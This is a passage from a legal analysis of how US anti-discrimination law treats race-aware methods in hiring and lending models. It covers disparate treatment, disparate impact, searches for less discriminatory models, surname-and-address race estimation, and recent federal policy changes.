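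Some corrections don't need this defence. If St George's had removed the negative weights that its program gave to women and non-white applicants, it would have stopped discriminating against them, not given them preference. The same is true of a lender that corrects records in which loan officers marked down one group's repayments, because an applicant who benefited from the error has no right to keep the advantage.

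In the Breeze case, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that the dating app was obliged to correct its algorithm. A company that is required to make such a correction is unlikely to need special permission to favour a group. The same applies to a lender that trains ten models and chooses the least discriminatory of the equally accurate ones, because the test for indirect discrimination already requires it to choose that model.

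A correction is harder to classify when the records are accurate. In the earlier postcode example, a lender that gives every group 1 applicant 10 extra points to close the gap favours them because of their group, and would probably have to defend this as positive action. If the lender only removes the 6-point penalty for living in postcode A, it corrects a prediction that was wrong for group 2 applicants who live there, without using any applicant's ethnicity.

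## Disparate treatment in US law and whether training is covered

Disparate treatment is the American counterpart of direct discrimination. An employer, lender or landlord commits it by treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, and has few defences. Developers who use race to make a model fairer therefore risk being sued by applicants who would have done better without the change.

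### Three rules and their wording

Title VII bans employment discrimination "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". An applicant can prove the causal link by showing either that race was a but-for cause, meaning the outcome would have been different without it, or that it was a motivating factor, meaning it contributed to the decision. An employer that would have decided the same way without the motivating factor is still liable but avoids some remedies.

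Title VII's main prohibition and its motivating-factor clause suggest different answers about whether training is covered. The main prohibition concerns "such individual's" race, and a model trained on data about former employees' race has not used the applicant's. The motivating-factor clause, which Congress added in 1991, applies when race motivated "any employment practice", and choosing a training method could be such a practice.

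In 1991 Congress also added section 703(l), which forbids employers to adjust scores on "employment related tests", use different cut-offs, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race or sex. According to Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, Congress was responding to the way the Department of Labor scored a federal aptitude test. State employment agencies used the test to refer applicants to employers, and the department had converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's racial group. A raw score of 300 might put a white applicant in the 45th percentile and a Black applicant in the 83rd.

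Bent argues that section 703(l) does not cover hiring models. Congress wrote "tests" there but used the broader term "employment practice" elsewhere in Title VII, and the 1991 debates were about ability tests. This argument is persuasive for a model that reads CVs, but less so for one that scores applicants' answers to an online exercise, which looks much like a test.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars creditors from taking a prohibited basis, such as race or sex, into account "in any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants". This wording is broader than Title VII's because it covers the lender's system, not only its treatment of an individual. A scoring system includes its weights, so a court could find that a lender took race into account by using race to set those weights. The lender would reply that its system considers applicants' income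 and debts but not their race.

Regulation B's exception for age gives the broader reading some support. A lender may use age as a predictive factor in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. The regulation defines such systems partly by how lenders develop them, which is by comparing past applicants who proved creditworthy with others who did not. Its drafters therefore knew that lenders build scoring systems from old records, and they made no similar exception for race. However, the exception covers age as an input to the scoring system, so it does not show that the drafters had considered the use of an attribute only in training.

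### Why an accurate average is no defence

Women live longer than men on average, so a lifetime pension costs more to provide for women. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore required female employees to pay about 15 percent more into their pension fund than men on the same salary. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII.

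Nobody disputed the statistics, but Title VII protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. A woman who would die at 70 had to pay for other women's longer lives. The court held that "even a true generalization about the class" does not justify treating an individual this way. It also did not matter that the department had no hostility towards women and only wanted its fund to balance.

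Ho and Xiang (2020) note in *Affirmative Algorithms* that the court later applied the same reasoning to a plan that collected equal contributions but paid women less each month. They also cite a constitutional case, *Craig v. Boren*, about a state that set a higher drinking age for men. Police had arrested 2 percent of the men in the age group for driving under the influence and 0.18 percent of the women, but the court held that this elevenfold difference did not justify the rule.

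*Manhart* therefore rules out the most obvious defence of a model that deducts points for race or sex, which is that the deduction makes its predictions more accurate. But the court said it was not questioning insurers' practice of considering the composition of a whole workforce when estimating a pension plan's cost. An employer with many female employees may therefore budget for longer retirements, as long as it does not charge women more than men. The European Commission made much the same distinction for insurance in 2011.

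A developer could cite that passage to defend training-only use, because in both cases a calculation uses information about a group without making any individual's treatment depend on their own sex. The comparison is imperfect, because a pension budget affects all employees alike, whereas a model's weights help decide which applicants succeed.

### From the weights to the rejected applicant

The argument that training with race is disparate treatment has four steps:

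1. The developers used race to set the model's weights.
2. Without race, the weights would have been different.
3. With those other weights, this applicant would have got the job.
4. The employer therefore rejected the applicant because of race.

Suppose an employer hires everyone who scores at least 70. Its ordinary model is

score = 60 + 2 × (years of experience)

The developers find that it selects few Black applicants. They add a fairness constraint in training, and the software produces a new formula:

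score = 58 + 2 × (years of experience) + 6 × (attended college C)

Most graduates of college C are Black. A white applicant with five years of experience and a degree from another college would have scored 70 under the first formula and been hired. She scores 68 under the second and is rejected.

The first two steps are easy to prove if she can obtain the employer's files. Bent explains that she could prove the third by having a programmer disable the lines of code that impose the constraint, retrain the model and compare her results under the two versions. If she would have been hired only under the unconstrained model, she has unusually strong evidence that the constraint was the reason she didn't get the job. Getting that far is difficult in practice, because she needs enough evidence to start a lawsuit before a court will order the employer to hand over its code and data.

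Disparate treatment also requires intent, and software has none. Bent argues that the intent lies in the instructions a person gives the software. Someone who only tells a computer to pick good employees may not intend to use race, but someone who also tells it to limit racial gaps does.

The fourth step is the contested one. If the white applicant had been Black and her application otherwise the same, she would still have scored 68 and been rejected.

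The two comparisons give different answers because one removes the constraint, which changes the employer's method, while the other changes only the applicant's race. Race made a difference in the first comparison but not in the second. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which extended Title VII to sexual orientation, the Supreme Court described the test for but-for causation as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. It had no reason to decide which of these two things to change for a trained model.

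The words "such individual's race" favour a test that changes the applicant's race and checks whether the decision changes. But that test alone would excuse an employer who used racial data to find the colleges that Black applicants attend and then deducted points from graduates of those colleges. A white graduate would lose the same points, so the employer would pass the test. No court would accept this as neutral treatment, so the employer's purpose must matter as well.

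### A police exam designed with race in mind

The best authority for the opposing view is *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Nassau County, near New York City, had used police entrance exams on which Black, Latino and female applicants did much worse than others. Under a settlement with the Department of Justice, experts from both sides developed a new exam, and more than 25,000 people took it in 1994.

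The exam had 25 sections. After the applicants took it, the experts compared combinations of sections by how well each measured what the job requires and how much it disadvantaged minority applicants. They recommended a combination of nine sections. Another combination would have disadvantaged minority applicants less, but they rejected it because it was the least relevant to the job.

Sixty-eight applicants sued, arguing that an exam designed to help Black applicants necessarily discriminated against everyone else. They said they would have done better if the county had counted the sections on cognitive ability. The court dismissed the case without a trial, rejecting the claims under the Constitution, Title VII and the 1991 provision that became section 703(l). It found that the county had been conscious of race when it designed the exam but had scored every applicant the same way, with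 a single cut-off. It held that wanting to reduce one group's disadvantage did not amount to intending to harm the others.

The parallel with training is close. The experts used data on race to decide which sections would count, much as software uses it to decide which inputs get weight. They then applied one scoring rule to everyone. The white applicant in the example is in the same position as the 68 plaintiffs, who lost even though a different combination of sections might have got some of them hired.

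The county's case differs from a developer's in two ways. The experts made a limited number of choices and could give a job-related reason for each, whereas software with a fairness constraint may give points for a college only because its graduates are Black. The county was also acting under court-approved settlements after earlier exams had disadvantaged minorities, and most developers are not. The decision binds only courts within the Second Circuit.

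### The firefighters' results

Ten years later the Supreme Court decided *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the main authority against race-conscious corrections. New Haven had held promotion exams in its fire department. All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. Of the nine eligible for captain, seven were white and two were Hispanic. The city discarded the results because it feared that Black firefighters would sue over the exams' disparate impact. Firefighters who had passed then sued the city and won.

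The court held that the city had rejected the results because the higher-scoring candidates were white, and that its good intentions did not change this. An employer may reject results for this reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides unequal results, this requires strong evidence either that the exam was not job-related or that the employer had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity.

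For a developer, the timing matters most. Some of the firefighters had studied for months and had reason to expect that the city would use the results. The court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. It also did not object to how New Haven's contractor had prepared the exams, which included interviewing a disproportionate number of minority firefighters about the job.

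Training normally takes place before anyone applies, so it falls on the permitted side of that line. Job applicants also do not study for a model that screens their CVs. But an employer that scores its applicants, sees that most of the successful ones are white, and then refits the model before making offers comes much closer to what New Haven did.

*Ricci* also makes part of *Hayden* less secure. The experts in Nassau County chose the nine sections after the applicants had taken all 25, so they knew how each choice would affect the racial composition of those who passed. The county had not announced in advance which sections would count, and that may distinguish the case from *Ricci*. A developer who relies on *Hayden* would still be wise to settle on a model before scoring real applicants.

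### Affirmative action or no discrimination at all

American scholars disagree about whether a race-aware model needs a special justification. Bent assumes that it does. He considers a fairness constraint disparate treatment unless the employer has a defence, and he thinks the *Ricci* defence is hard to use. An employer would have to show that its unconstrained model was probably unlawful, but that model predicts job performance more accurately than the constrained one, so a court may find it justified.

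He therefore turns to affirmative action, which the Supreme Court accepted under Title VII in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). Black workers held 1.83 percent of the skilled jobs at an aluminium plant, in an area where they made up 39 percent of the workforce. The company reserved half the places in a training programme for them until the shares roughly matched. The court upheld the plan. In that case and a later one about women, it required an obvious imbalance in a traditionally segregated type of job. It also required that the plan not unnecessarily harm other workers and not be meant to maintain a permanent balance.

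According to Bent, a fairness constraint meets the second requirement relatively easily because it does not bar anyone from being hired. The first requirement, an existing imbalance in the workforce, is harder to meet. A technology company with few female engineers could meet it, but an employer with a balanced workforce could not, even if tests showed that its new model would reject most women. Bent proposes that courts accept such test results in place of an existing imbalance. No Supreme Court decision has gone that far, and a lender could use these employment cases only by analogy.

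Ho and Xiang start from a similar point for public authorities, which the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds directly. Courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications, so an authority must have a compelling reason to use race and must use it no more than necessary. Ho and Xiang compare fairness methods with a University of Michigan admissions system that gave minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale. The Supreme Court struck down the admissions system in 2003, partly because it was so mechanical, which models are too by nature.

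Ho and Xiang suggest that authorities rely instead on cases about public contracts, where courts have sometimes allowed numerical preferences for minority-owned businesses. The authority must show with data that it contributed to the discrimination it wants to remedy. If its past practices lowered minority applicants' scores by an average of 20 points, a 20-point correction would have a basis. This gives developers a principled way to set the size of a correction. Ho and Xiang acknowledge that it also leaves many biases uncorrected, because an authority can rarely trace a disparity to its own conduct.

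Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that both analyses start with the wrong question. A court should ask whether a method discriminates against anyone before asking whether it qualifies as affirmative action. She cites *Duffy v. Wolle*, in which an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse group of applicants and then hired a woman. A male applicant sued and lost. The wider search had reduced his chances, but the law does not treat competition from a larger number of qualified applicants as a harm.

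By the same reasoning, Kim thinks developers may lawfully use race in several ways when building a model, without any special defence. If supervisors gave Black employees worse reviews than equally productive white colleagues, a developer could remove those reviews from the training data. The developer would be acting with race in mind, but white applicants have no right to a model that gives them an unfair advantage. Developers may also change what the model predicts. Kim describes an American health care model that predicted patients' future costs to decide who needed extra care. Black patients received less care for the same illnesses, so the model underestimated their needs. Researchers greatly reduced the disparity by having it predict chronic illness instead.

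Kim also disputes the third step of the argument about weights. Claiming that an applicant would have been hired without the constraint requires knowing which model the employer would have used instead. Equally accurate models often disagree about individuals, so there is no single correct model to use as the baseline. Even training on a different random sample of the same records can change the result for a particular person.

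This objection is weaker if the employer added a constraint to a finished model, because the earlier version is an obvious baseline. The applicant's expert could also train 1,000 versions with the constraint and 1,000 without it. If she would have been hired under 900 of the unconstrained versions and only 100 of the constrained ones, randomness does not explain the difference. Kim would answer that, as in *Duffy*, a change in someone's odds is not enough. But in *Duffy* the employer widened the competition and then judged everyone on their qualifications, whereas a constraint changes how the employer judges them.

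Bent and Kim disagree less than it first appears. Bent analyses only one kind of method, a constraint that limits racial gaps, and Kim agrees that methods aimed at proportional results are legally risky. Kim argues persuasively that repairing bad data or choosing a better outcome to predict does not require an affirmative action plan. Bent's caution seems justified for a constraint that makes training search automatically for any weights that close the gap.

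Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, reports that fear of liability discourages companies from using protected attributes to measure bias, let alone correct it. She proposes that courts use causal reasoning to distinguish between using race to counteract its influence on the data and using it to add to that influence. The proposal fits the statutory words "because of", but it requires developers to know how race affected their data, and they often don't.

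### Different traits for different groups

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends using race beyond training, when a model makes predictions. Her example is a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants, perhaps because more Black people lose their homes for reasons unrelated to crime. A model that doesn't know a defendant's race has to give housing the same weight for everyone, so it overestimates the risk for many Black defendants. Hellman argues that the law may allow the model to use race to decide which other traits to consider.

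Suppose unstable housing raises the true risk by 20 percentage points for white defendants and by nothing for Black defendants, and that defendants with unstable housing are split evenly between the two groups. A model without access to race would give unstable housing a single weight of about 10 points, which is too low for white defendants and too high for Black defendants. A model with access to race can use 20 points for white defendants and 0 for Black defendants.

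Hellman argues that the model then uses race to interpret another fact, not as a reason to think someone dangerous. Kim agrees that there are strong arguments for allowing this, since such a model may be more accurate for everyone and does not aim at a fixed proportion for each group.

However, two defendants with the same housing and record would then get different scores because of their race, and the white defendant could be jailed as a result. In employment, Hellman's argument is hard to reconcile with *Manhart*, because the longevity tables in that case were also accurate on average. Bent's article opens with a similar case, in which a fire department gives a written test 75 percent of the weight for white candidates and 25 percent for the others because the test predicts performance better for white candidates. He concludes that this would violate Title VII even though the department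 has a legitimate reason. Hellman's argument mainly concerns the Constitution, under which courts have left more room for debate about what counts as a racial classification.

### After Students for Fair Admissions

Most of this scholarship is older than *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina unlawful. The Court found the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, too vague for a court to measure. It also objected that the programmes had no end date and relied on stereotypes, and that race necessarily counted against some applicants because places were limited.

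After the ruling, a public authority can no longer expect a court to accept diversity as a reason for giving race a weight in a model. It is also harder to argue that race is harmless as one input among hundreds, because the universities had considered race alongside many other factors. Kim had relied on earlier cases in which the court allowed universities to consider race in this way.

The court still accepted remedying specific, identified discrimination as a compelling reason, so the approach Ho and Xiang recommended is still available, though narrower. Three weeks after the ruling, a federal court in Tennessee barred the government from presuming that members of certain racial groups are disadvantaged when it awards contracts to small businesses.

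*Students for Fair Admissions* did not interpret Title VII or Regulation B, and *Weber* is still binding. But Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that Title VII is worded much like Title VI, the statute that applied to Harvard. Employers who rely on *Weber* run the risk that the Supreme Court will overrule it.

The ruling also left open whether an institution may choose race-neutral criteria to change the racial mix of those it admits, which is the issue closest to training-only use. The majority warned universities against using indirect means to do what the ruling forbids. Yet the court has since declined to hear challenges to two policies of this kind, both of which lower courts had upheld. Under one, a selective school in Virginia reserved places for the best pupils from each middle school. Under the other, schools in Boston allocated places largely by grades and postcode.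 A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the lower courts' rulings bind only courts in their own regions.

Two developments in 2025 increased the risk for employers. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of a majority group do not need stronger evidence than others to bring a claim under Title VII. The plaintiff was a heterosexual woman who said she lost out to gay colleagues, but the ruling equally helps a white applicant who challenges a fairness constraint. In July, the Department of Justice issued guidance for organisations that receive federal money. It treats neutral criteria as unlawful if an organisation chose them as proxies to favour a racial group. The guidance does not bind courts and is hard to reconcile with *Hayden*, but it indicates whom the government may investigate.

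### Four designs, from most to least risky

No court appears to have decided whether using race only in training is disparate treatment, although the American cases involving Meta and Upstart included a review of how a model was built. The ranking below is therefore a prediction based on rulings about pensions, exams and admissions.

| Design | Does the applicant's own race affect the score? | What race does during development | Closest ruling | Risk |
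|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race as an input | Yes | Gets a weight of its own | *Manhart* | Very high |
| Fairness constraint in training | Not directly | Pushes the weights towards a target | *Ricci* and *Hayden* | Substantial |
| Reweighted data | Not directly | Changes how much past records count | *Ricci* on test design | Moderate |
| Choice among finished models | No | Helps decide which model to use | *Hayden* | Lowest |

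Using race as an input is the riskiest because the outcome can change under both comparisons, whether the developers remove race or the applicant's race is different. Separate cut-offs for each group raise the same problem, and section 703(l) forbids them outright if the model counts as a test. A lender that used race this way would also be taking it into account in its scoring system on any reading of Regulation B. Hellman's argument might help a public authority, but it is weak support for a company's use of race in hiring or lending.

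The employer's best argument for a fairness constraint is that every applicant faces the same formula. But the employer told the software to reach a racial result, and the software may have done so by rewarding traits unrelated to the job. In the simulation by Lipton and colleagues, a method of this kind increased the number of women hired by favouring long hair. A rejected short-haired woman could show that the employer had replaced a relevant criterion with a proxy for sex. The employer's position is even weaker if the model can infer race from its inputs, as Lohaus and colleagues' networks could infer sex from photographs, because the applicant's own race may then affect the score.

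Some constraints are also easier to defend than others. A constraint that requires equal selection rates resembles a quota, which American courts have objected to most consistently. One that requires the model to be equally accurate for each group is easier to defend, because it serves the employer's interest in finding good employees. Averaging out the attribute, as Pope and Sydnor proposed, is easier still to defend, because it sets no target for any group.

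Reweighting covers practices with very different risks. If a data set contains few Black employees, a developer might give their records more weight so that the model learns as much about them as about others. Kim considers this kind of oversampling lawful, and *Ricci* offers some support, because the court did not object to New Haven's contractor oversampling minority firefighters. The method corrects a shortage of information without assuming that one group should do better.

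Weights that depend on both race and outcome are harder to defend. In the earlier example of reweighted loan records, such weights made the groups' repayment rates equal. If the original records were accurate, the developer has changed the facts the model learns from in order to reach a racial balance. A court could treat this like a fairness constraint, because the two methods can produce the same weights. If the records were biased, the developer would be correcting an error, which is much easier to defend.

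Choosing among finished models carries the least risk. Suppose an employer trains ten models without using race, and all ten predict performance about equally well. The first selects Black applicants at 70 percent of the rate for white applicants, and the tenth at 90 percent. The employer chooses the tenth. Race has not affected any model's weights, every applicant faces the same rule, and the employer can explain the choice much as Nassau County explained its choice of nine sections. An applicant whom the first model would have selected had no right to be judged by that model.

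An employer's legal position weakens as it tries more models. Bent observes that a fairness constraint could be described as a computer repeating this procedure very quickly, trying a neutral model, checking the gap, rejecting the model and trying the next. An employer that generates a million models and keeps the one with the smallest gap may end up with the same weights as if it had imposed a constraint. The employer's reasons for its choice protect it more than the number of models does. The experts in *Hayden* accepted a somewhat larger gap to keep the exam relevant to the job, and an employer that can document a similar decision is in a much stronger position than one that looked only at race.

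### Race used only to improve prediction

A developer may also train with race solely to improve accuracy. The defences discussed so far assume that the developer wanted to reduce a disadvantage, but an employer that only wanted better predictions has no affirmative action plan and was not trying to avoid liability for disparate impact.

Under *Manhart*, using race as an input at prediction time is disparate treatment in employment, even if the employer wants only an accurate forecast, as the Los Angeles department did. Bent suggests that an employer may lack the necessary intent if it only gives the software access to race and asks it to find good employees. That seems too lenient toward a developer who deliberately includes a column for race, though it may be right for one who doesn't know the column is there.

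If the developer withholds race at prediction time, the legal result depends on how the developer used it in training. A developer who averages race out does so to measure the effect of experience or income correctly, and no applicant's score then depends on race. This is probably lawful under Title VII. It is less certain to be lawful under Regulation B, because that regulation's ban on taking race into account in a scoring system has no exception for good statistical practice.

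A different method uses race to make the permitted inputs more informative. A developer could train a neural network to predict both whether borrowers will default and what race they are. If default rates differ by race, learning to recognise race may help the network to predict default. The developer then removes the output for race and keeps the rest. The finished model has no input or output for race, but it has learned to detect race from names, addresses and spending, and to use it in predicting default.

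This is the training-only design most likely to count as disparate treatment. The developer deliberately used race to build a substitute for it, and the substitute lowers some applicants' scores because people of their race defaulted more often in the past. *Manhart* forbids that generalisation when an employer makes it openly. Kim, who defends many race-aware methods, accepts that a developer who uses racial data to find proxies and exclude a group has discriminated, even if the model never receives anyone's race. Her example involves a developer who wants to exclude people. A developer who wants only accuracy could argue that any exclusion was a side effect, but the Los Angeles pension fund in *Manhart* could have made the same argument.

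## Disparate impact and the pressure to use protected data in development

A company that uses race to adjust a model risks a claim of disparate treatment. If it ignores race, it may still be liable under the doctrine of disparate impact, which can apply to a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever the company intended. To test its model for disparate impact, the company needs to know which group each person belongs to.

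### The three steps of a claim

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. In the state, 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of Black men had finished high school, and the company could not show that either requirement measured the ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII even if the company had not intended to discriminate.

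A claim now usually proceeds as follows:

1. The applicant shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same need with a smaller disparity.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants. Dividing the Black approval rate by the white rate gives 0.75, which lenders call the adverse impact ratio. Under federal employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a rough warning sign, and many lenders also use this measure. The lender will defend its model by saying that it predicts default, which is easy to show if the lender trained it on defaults.

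The case then depends on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. A second model might be just as accurate and approve 58 percent of white and 52 percent of Black applicants. Since accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models, the lender has to compare their approval rates by race. This part of the doctrine therefore gives developers a reason to use the data they are meant to avoid under other rules.

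American law has changed on who must look for the alternative. In 1971 a federal appeals court required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed. Four years later the Supreme Court said the worker had to prove that one did. After a 1989 ruling made disparate impact claims much harder to win, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. It referred to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the ruling, without defining what the worker has to prove about alternatives.

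### A duty to search

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should have to search for a less discriminatory alternative before they use a model with a disparate impact. Its premise is model multiplicity, which means that models with the same error rate can be wrong about different people. Höltgen and Oliver found this in census and unemployment data. If a model makes 10 errors among 100 people, there are about 17 trillion ways to distribute those errors, and some treat the groups more equally than others.

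Black and colleagues conclude that a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy almost always exists, but that a developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find it. The counting argument alone does not prove this, because a model can separate people only if their inputs differ, and most of those 17 trillion patterns correspond to no formula that software could fit. The practical evidence is stronger. In one experiment they cite on a tool for predicting reoffending, alternatives within 1 percent of the original's accuracy cut the racial disparity in selection rates by more than 10 percent. An outside monitor also found less discriminatory alternatives to a model used by the lender Upstart.

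They accept that a search for a fairer model may achieve little. A very accurate model has few errors to redistribute, nobody knows in advance which change will help, and each new model costs money. They therefore propose a duty of reasonable effort. A lender would collect or estimate its borrowers' race and sex, then vary ordinary design choices such as the inputs, the treatment of missing entries and the number of passes through the training data. It would compare the resulting models, adopt a fairer one if it found one of equal accuracy, and record why it stopped searching. The lender would use the data on race and sex only to compare finished models, not to set their weights.

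Title VII makes the complaining party prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, which is the obvious objection to requiring companies to search for one. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a shorter version of the argument, answers that a model is hardly "necessary" to a business if reasonable effort would have turned up an equally accurate and fairer one. This would make the search part of the company's own defence. No court had addressed the question when the paper was written, but there is a good practical case for its answer, because a rejected applicant has neither the training data nor the code, while the developer compares candidate models anyway.

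### Checking every weighted sum

Trying out different models can reveal a less discriminatory alternative but cannot prove that none exists. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that can do both, at least for weighted-sum models. According to the paper, courts rarely reach the question of alternatives in lending cases and regulators usually settle first, so the law gives little guidance on how to search for them.

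Their method starts from the lender's existing model, f₀, and two of its error rates. One is the share of good borrowers it refuses, the other the share of defaulters it approves. The lender's profit depends on both, so the alternative model, f, may not do worse on either:

minimise the gap between the groups under f, subject to

good borrowers refused by f ≤ good borrowers refused by f₀

defaulters approved by f ≤ defaulters approved by f₀

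The gap here is the difference between the groups' rates of wrongful refusal. Most fairness software replaces the count of mistakes with a smooth approximation, which is faster to minimise but can miss a good solution. Gillis and colleagues use the actual count, with an optimisation technique that can rule out many sets of weights at once. The software also calculates a lower limit on the gap for any weighted sum. If the lender's present gap is already at that limit, the lender has proof that no model of this type would have a smaller gap on those data.

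They ran 18 audits, combining three public data sets with two types of original model and three scenarios, such as one in which a lender had since tightened its criteria. The data covered about 10,000 American credit files, 1,000 German loans and 32,561 income records. They compared men and women in the German and income data, and people with short and long credit histories in the credit files. Lenders use this difference in credit history as a stand-in for protected attributes.

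In all 18 audits, Gillis and colleagues found a model with a smaller gap, and the improvement held in 15 of them when they tested the models on people whose data they had not used in the search. In one audit of the credit files, the gap fell from 13.9 to 3.3 points and both error rates fell slightly.

The figure of 18 comes from a slightly lenient count. In three audits of the German data, the alternative approved slightly more defaulters than the original, and Gillis and colleagues say they could treat these as cases with no true alternative. The German audit sample contained only 200 people, so the excess was about one borrower. In another audit of the same sample, the alternative refused none of the good borrowers, while the original refused 36 percent. An improvement that large probably reflects the peculiarities of those 200 people, so the results on fresh data matter more.

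The method also uses each person's group to set the weights. A lender that deployed the resulting model would take on the legal risk of having trained it with a fairness constraint. A regulator or a rejected applicant can use the model only as evidence that the lender could have done better.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Regulation B generally forbids creditors from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lenders are the main exception, because federal law requires them to ask so that regulators can monitor lending. Other lenders may ask as part of a self-test of their compliance, if they explain the purpose and tell applicants they do not have to answer.

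Most lenders estimate race instead. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on the race of people with each surname and on where each racial group lives. For someone with surname s in neighbourhood g, the chance of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r. P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the neighbourhood. The sum runs over all groups, r′, so that the chances add up to 100 percent.

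Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black, 45 percent are white and 5 percent belong to other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 20 of every 100,000 Black Americans, 4 of every 100,000 white Americans and 10 of every 100,000 Americans in other groups.

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Residents per 100,000 of the group | Product | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
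| Black | 0.50 | 20 | 10.0 | 81% |
| White | 0.45 | 4 | 1.8 | 15% |
| Other | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 4% |

If the same applicant moved to a neighbourhood where the three figures were 2, 8 and 5, the estimated chance of being Black would drop to 21 percent.

Even if the method works perfectly, about 19 of every 100 people with the estimate in the table are not Black. The method also assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, which is false where, for example, relatives with the same surname settle near one another. The census counts residents, who may differ from loan applicants. Because many Black and white Americans share surnames, the estimate often depends mostly on the address, and the method tends to miss Black borrowers in mainly white suburbs.

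A lender can avoid sorting people into groups by counting this applicant as 0.81 of a Black applicant, but the measured gap may still be wrong. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80 percent chance of being Black, the other half have a 20 percent chance, and everyone else is white. The model approves 50 percent of Black and 70 percent of white applicants, wherever they live. Approval rates are then 54 percent in the first half (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70) and 66 percent in the second. The lender's estimates are

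Black approval rate: 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 66 = 56.4 percent

white approval rate: 0.2 × 54 + 0.8 × 66 = 63.6 percent

BISG estimates a gap of 7.2 points when the real gap is 20. If the model had treated everyone with the same surname and neighbourhood alike, the estimate would have been exact. BISG is therefore much better at detecting a penalty on postcodes than a disparity between neighbours, such as one caused by differences in inherited wealth. It can also exaggerate a gap if Black applicants do better than white applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood.

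### How lenders understand the law

In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) studied how lenders handle these issues. They approached more than 100 people and interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators for up to an hour each. Nobody from a small lender or a state regulator took part, and the interviews predate the federal changes of 2026.

Every interviewee at a lender covered by the lending laws described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. These teams usually start by checking a model's inputs for protected attributes and obvious proxies, and some teams sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. For models that approve or price loans, they then compare outcomes by group. Many interviewees called BISG, which estimates race and ethnicity from surname and address, the industry standard. They credited a paper from the Consumer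 Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer credit, with making it so. Because regulators accept these estimates, lenders have little reason to ask borrowers for their race and ethnicity.

When a test shows a gap, most lenders remove one input, retrain the model, and repeat this for each input. That can work for a short formula, but in a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs, the others often make up for the missing one. A few lenders train thousands of models and pick the fairest one that performs within 1 or 2 percent of the best. Others accept no loss of performance, and one vendor recalled modellers who treated a difference of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful. Another vendor found this inconsistent, because lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent over time before they retrain it.

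Lenders read the ban on disparate treatment broadly. One lawyer said people in the industry don't think they can use demographics when building a model, even to reduce discrimination. Many lenders therefore keep data on race away from the people who build models. A separate team tests the models and may tell the builders to change one without showing them the results, so the builders have to guess what to change. One engineer left a company partly because of this.

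A lawyer at another institution described a tool that lets builders check for bias without seeing anyone's race. The institution limits how often builders can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could tune the model until the gap disappeared, which would amount to training on race indirectly. Other companies are less cautious. One engineer's legal department approved an automated search that used measured gaps to choose which models to try next, and another engineer's company used neural networks to remove bias. Black and colleagues disagree with the industry's view that such methods amount to disparate treatment, though they leave the legal argument to others.

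Lenders did this work more because of regulators' visits than because of lawsuits. Federal examiners inspect lenders routinely, whether or not anyone has complained, and they expected to see tests and records of a search for alternatives. Most lenders tested only for race and sex, because that seemed to satisfy the examiners. Employers face no comparable inspections, because the agency that enforces Title VII acts almost entirely on complaints. One lawyer warned that testing without a legal mandate could add to a company's legal risk.

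### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the order, the doctrine pushes companies to consider race and balance their results by group. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact. By August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing such claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

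The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026, made the biggest change for credit models. Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, since 1977. It now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not provide for this test.

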